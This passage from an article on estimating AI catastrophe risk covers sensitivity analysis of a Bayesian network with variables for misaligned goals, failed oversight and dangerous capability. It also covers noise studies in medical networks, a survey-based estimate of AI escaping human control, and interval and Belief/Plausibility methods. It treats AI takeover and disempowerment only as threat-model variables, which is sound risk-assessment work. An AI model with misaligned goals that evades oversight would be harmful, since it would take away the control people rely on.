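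The objection is much weaker for the table of a phishing attack than for the row in which M is true. For rows about misaligned goals, the panel should at least exclude the system under assessment and other models from the same developer.

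## Which numbers in a table matter most, and how exact must they be?

Whether people or language models fill in a table, the modeller has time to check only some of the entries closely. Sensitivity analysis helps to choose which ones by measuring how much the model's result changes when one number changes. When the result is the overall probability of an event, the calculation takes a single multiplication.

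### The slope of an entry

In the invented example, the probability of a catastrophe is the sum of eight products, and each entry of the table appears in only one of them. If x is the entry for the row in which M and G are true, then

P(C) = 0.0237 + 0.056 × x

Here 0.0237 is the sum of the other seven products, and 0.056 is the probability that M and G are true and U is false. The total is therefore linear in x, with a slope equal to the probability of that combination of parents. Raising x from 0.30 to 0.50 adds 0.20 × 0.056, or 1.1 percentage points. Raising the entry for the row where no parent is true from 0.001 to 0.01, a tenfold increase, adds only 0.009 × 0.336, or 0.3 points.

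The slopes depend only on the parents' probabilities, so a modeller can calculate them before asking about any row. The row in which M, U and G are all true may be the hardest to picture, but its slope is just 0.024, so doubling its entry from 0.38 to 0.76 would add 0.9 percentage points.

The total is also linear in each parent's own probability, with a slope equal to the probability of a catastrophe when the parent is true minus the probability when it is false. For M (misaligned goals), the slope is 0.143 − 0.015, or about 0.129, so raising M's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 1.3 percentage points to the total. The slope is 0.082 for G and 0.043 for U.

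### Probabilities after evidence

A probability updated on evidence behaves differently, because Bayes' rule divides one total by another. If a catastrophe has happened, the probability that a system had misaligned goals is

P(M given C) = (0.0119 + 0.056 × x) ÷ (0.0237 + 0.056 × x)

The numerator is the probability that M and C both occur, and the denominator is the probability of C. Both are linear in x, so their ratio follows a curve as x changes. The ratio is 60% when x is 0.10, 71% when x is 0.30 and 77% when x is 0.50, so equal increases in x raise it by less and less.

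When the evidence is rare, a small error in one table entry can change the result a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning sign comes before half of all catastrophes and appears in 0.1% of cases where no catastrophe follows. With a 4.05% prior probability, seeing the sign raises the probability of a catastrophe to 95%. If the false-alarm rate is 1% instead of 0.1%, the probability rises only to 68%, a difference of 27 points from an error of less than one point.

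*Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (Onisko and Druzdzel, 2024) reports that Linda van der Gaag and Silja Renooij found entries this sensitive in typical networks.

### Deciding where to spend the interviews

These slopes suggest a way to divide up the experts' time:

1. Ask for a rough value and a plausible range for every number, using a quick method such as the cancer specialists' scale.
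2. Multiply the width of each range by the slope. The result, the swing, is how far that number alone could move the total.
3. Use a careful method such as IDEA for the numbers with the largest swings.
4. Recalculate, because changing one number can change the slopes of others.

The table applies the first two steps to the invented example, with invented ranges.

| Parents that are true | Slope | Plausible range of the entry | Swing in percentage points |
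|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.336 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.3 |
| M | 0.084 | 0.005 to 0.08 | 0.6 |
| U | 0.144 | 0.002 to 0.05 | 0.7 |
| G | 0.224 | 0.0005 to 0.01 | 0.2 |
| M and U | 0.036 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.3 |
| M and G | 0.056 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 2.8 |
| U and G | 0.096 | 0.03 to 0.30 | 2.6 |
| M, U and G | 0.024 | 0.15 to 0.70 | 1.3 |

The three rows in which oversight fails and a danger is present account for three quarters of the combined swing. But the parents' probabilities may deserve attention before any of the rows. If the probability of M could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5, its swing is 5.8 points, twice the largest swing from any row. A range of 0.2 to 0.7 for G gives a swing of 4.1 points.

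Sensitivity analysis can also show when to stop refining the numbers. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, a study of a diagnostic network, starts from the observation that in most decision problems, precision beyond a certain point hardly changes the decision. Suppose a regulator's limit for C is 5%, and the current total is 4.05%. The entry for M and G could rise from 0.30 to 0.47 before the total crossed the limit. The entry for G alone could rise from 0.002 to 0.044, or 22 times its value. The probability of M could rise only from 0.20 to 0.27, and few experts could rule out an error of that size. This test changes one number at a time, so several smaller errors in the same direction could also cross the limit.

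### How much error a diagnostic network tolerates

In *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when many entries are wrong at once. They took three parts of the CPCS medical network, with 42, 146 and 245 events, and added random errors to the link probabilities, the leaks or the diseases' prior probabilities, one kind at a time. They then ran simulated patients through 273 versions of the networks and recorded the average probability each version gave to the truth about each disease.

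The researchers added noise to the log-odds at three levels. At the lowest, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten, so a probability of 0.8 would end up between 0.29 and 0.98 about two thirds of the time. At the highest, a typical error was a factor of a thousand. Even so, performance fell only modestly. Errors in the link probabilities reduced performance most, mainly by making the network miss diseases that were present. Errors in the leak probabilities mainly produced false alarms.

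Henrion and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that diagnosis often ends with a probability close to 0 or 1, because many symptoms and test results point the same way, and errors change such a probability very little. The other is that their measure is an average, which can look steady while the answers for individual patients are badly wrong. If the right probability of a disease is 0.7, a network that always gives 0.7 has the same average score as one that gives 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half.

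When Onisko and Druzdzel repeated the test on Hepar II, a network of 70 events for diagnosing liver disease, noise barely changed the average, but it changed the order of the most likely diseases in individual patients. They then used real patient records to count how often the top diagnosis was correct in eight medical networks. Accuracy fell as noise increased in all eight, although errors that typically changed the odds by less than a factor of about 1.6 had little effect. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, also found that some networks for diagnosing faults in aeroplane systems were more sensitive than earlier work had suggested.

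Experts often introduce a different kind of error by rounding. In *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, Onisko and Druzdzel rounded all 2,139 probabilities in Hepar II to increasingly coarse scales and tested each version on 699 patients.

| Probabilities in Hepar II | Correct top diagnosis, zeros left in | Correct top diagnosis, zeros replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to hundredths | 59.5% | 59.5% |
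| Rounded to tenths | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| Rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding to tenths halved the accuracy, but almost all the loss came from small probabilities that became zero. Once a network gives a disease a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. Replacing each new zero with a tiny value restored nearly all the accuracy, whether that value was 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01.

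### Why a forecast of a rare event tolerates less

Henrion and colleagues warn that networks used for prediction may be more sensitive to errors in their probabilities than networks used for diagnosis. There is good reason to expect this in models of AI catastrophe. A doctor needs the right disease at the top of the list, and the patient's symptoms can make up for poor starting numbers. Comparing the risk of catastrophe with a limit requires an accurate probability, and there is no similar evidence yet to correct a poor estimate.

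Random errors also don't cancel out when probabilities are small. Suppose the odds for an entry of 0.002 are equally likely to be ten times too low or ten times too high. The true entry is then either 0.020 or 0.0002, which average 0.010, five times the original. If every row of the invented table were this uncertain, the average total would be 8.3% instead of 4.05%. Onisko and Druzdzel saw a mild version of this effect in Hepar II, where noise slightly raised the average probability of the true disease, probably because most of the diseases were rare.

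Rounding also has a different effect. Rounding the invented table to tenths leaves only three entries above zero and gives a total of 3.6%, close to the unrounded total, though it sets the probability of catastrophe to zero while oversight holds. But if every entry were ten times smaller, they would all round to zero, and the total would equal whatever value replaced the zeros. Replacing them with 0.0001 gives 0.01% and replacing them with 0.01 gives 1%, a hundredfold difference from a choice that made little difference in Hepar II.

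The 2024 study's result on overconfidence is the most misleading one to apply to catastrophe models. Making probabilities too extreme hurt diagnosis less than random noise did, and much less than making them too cautious. Extreme probabilities tend to leave the most likely diagnosis unchanged. If an overconfident expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.0002 where the evidence supports 0.002, "no catastrophe" also remains the most likely outcome, but the expert has understated that row's risk by a factor of ten.

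A modeller who only wants to know which danger is more likely can probably use rougher numbers than one who needs the total risk. *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* reports that diagnosing faults with orders of magnitude worked about as well as with exact probabilities when the faults' prior probabilities were no higher than about 0.03.

### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

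An expert who gives 0.30 for a table entry may be fairly sure of it or may think anything from 0.10 to 0.60 is reasonable. A modeller can represent this second-order uncertainty with a distribution over the entry's possible values. Jackson and colleagues find that work on catastrophic AI risk usually describes this uncertainty with narrative or a set of scenarios and leaves it out of the calculation.

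A health economist entered an essay contest on AI risk run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The economist adapted Carlsmith's chain of six premises to the contest's question about AI systems escaping human control, and asked 42 readers of online forums on the subject for a probability at each step. A computer then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each step of a forecast, it picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same technique in 2018 to estimate how likely it is that humanity is alone in the universe.

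The average of the 5,000 forecasts was about 9.6%, but just over half were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The economist's headline figure was 1.6%, based on the geometric mean of the odds, which is an average taken on the log-odds scale.

The typical forecast falls below the average because a single low answer pulls down the whole product, and high answers can't raise it back, since no probability exceeds 1. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. The average product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The median forecast has three low steps and comes to 0.07%. Only one forecast in 64 has no low steps, but these forecasts come to 53% each and account for more than half of the average.

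Critics of the essay objected that drawing the answers independently mixes different people's views. The economist conceded the point and checked it by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. SaferAI avoids the problem by drawing one expert at a time.

| How the computer combined the answers | Average forecast | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| One random respondent for each step | 9.6% | 1.6% |
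| The same respondent for all six steps | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Independent sampling nearly halved the average, although missing answers may explain some of the drop. Most of the gap between the typical forecast and the average remained, so the objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

The choice of 1.6% as the headline is a more serious problem. If a coin toss decides whether we live in a world with no risk or one with a 20% risk, the probability of a catastrophe is 10%. A decision that depends on that probability should use the average, which is 9.6% on the economist's own figures, or 17.3% if each person's answers are kept together. The geometric mean can be a reasonable way to pool experts, as in logarithmic pooling, but most of the 5,000 forecasts combine answers from different respondents.

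The low typical value also comes from the model's structure. Suppose the six uncertain probabilities instead belonged to six separate routes, any one of which was enough to cause catastrophe. With each probability at 0.1 or 0.9, the median total probability would be 99.9% and the average 98.4%.

The distribution is still useful for deciding what to investigate. The economist compared forecasts below 3% with those above 35% to find the step whose answers differed most. Apart from the step about people deliberately using AI to destroy humanity, the two groups differed most on whether an AI system that seeks power could go on to disempower everyone. This was also the only step on which the 14 self-described experts clearly disagreed with the other respondents, putting the probability at about three in four rather than about one in two. Like the swings in the invented table, these differences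 identify a number worth more of the experts' time.

### Intervals instead of single numbers

A modeller who doubts that experts can give a distribution can ask for only a lower and an upper limit. A Bayesian network with such intervals in its tables is a kind of credal network, and its results are also intervals. With the eight ranges used for the swings, the probability of C lies between 1.3% and 10.2%. If the parents also have ranges (M from 0.05 to 0.5, U from 0.1 to 0.6 and G from 0.2 to 0.7), the interval widens to between 0.2% and 31%.

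This result can't settle whether the risk is above a limit of 5%. Updating on a catastrophe leaves even more uncertainty. With the parents fixed at their original values and only the eight rows uncertain, the probability of misaligned goals given a catastrophe could be anywhere from 19% to 95%. The intervals don't even establish that failed oversight raises the risk, since at one extreme the probability of a catastrophe is 3.0% when oversight fails and 3.5% when it holds.

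That last conclusion is easy to recover by adding the constraint that failed oversight never lowers the risk. The extreme case needs some rows in which failed oversight makes a catastrophe less likely, which any expert would reject, and the constraint rules them out. Intervals therefore work best alongside judgements about which rows should have higher probabilities.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, goes further and argues that a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging only from those three sides, the probability of a star is 1/3. Belief in a star is the strength of the evidence for it, which is 1/6 because you know that one of the six sides has a star. Its Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1, which is 4/6 because you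 know that two sides are blank.

An expert on AI catastrophe would divide their certainty into three parts that add up to one: evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn's formula for the probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who assigns 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gets a probability of 25%. One who assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 also gets 25%, even though that expert knows almost nothing. Lohn recommends asking experts two more questions, how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it won't.

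The answers could show why experts disagree. Lohn points out that two groups who put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and 25% could have the same Belief in it and differ only in how much evidence against it they think they have.

Combining the experts' judgments is harder. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their Plausibility is 1. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one common combination rule gives 0.042 for both measures, and another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability.

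The method would also double the number of judgements needed to fill a table, from one per row to two. The invented table would need 16, and a table with ten yes-or-no parents would need 2,048. A modeller could ask the extra questions only for the few rows with the largest swings, where it would help most to know whether an expert's 0.30 rests on evidence or on ignorance.
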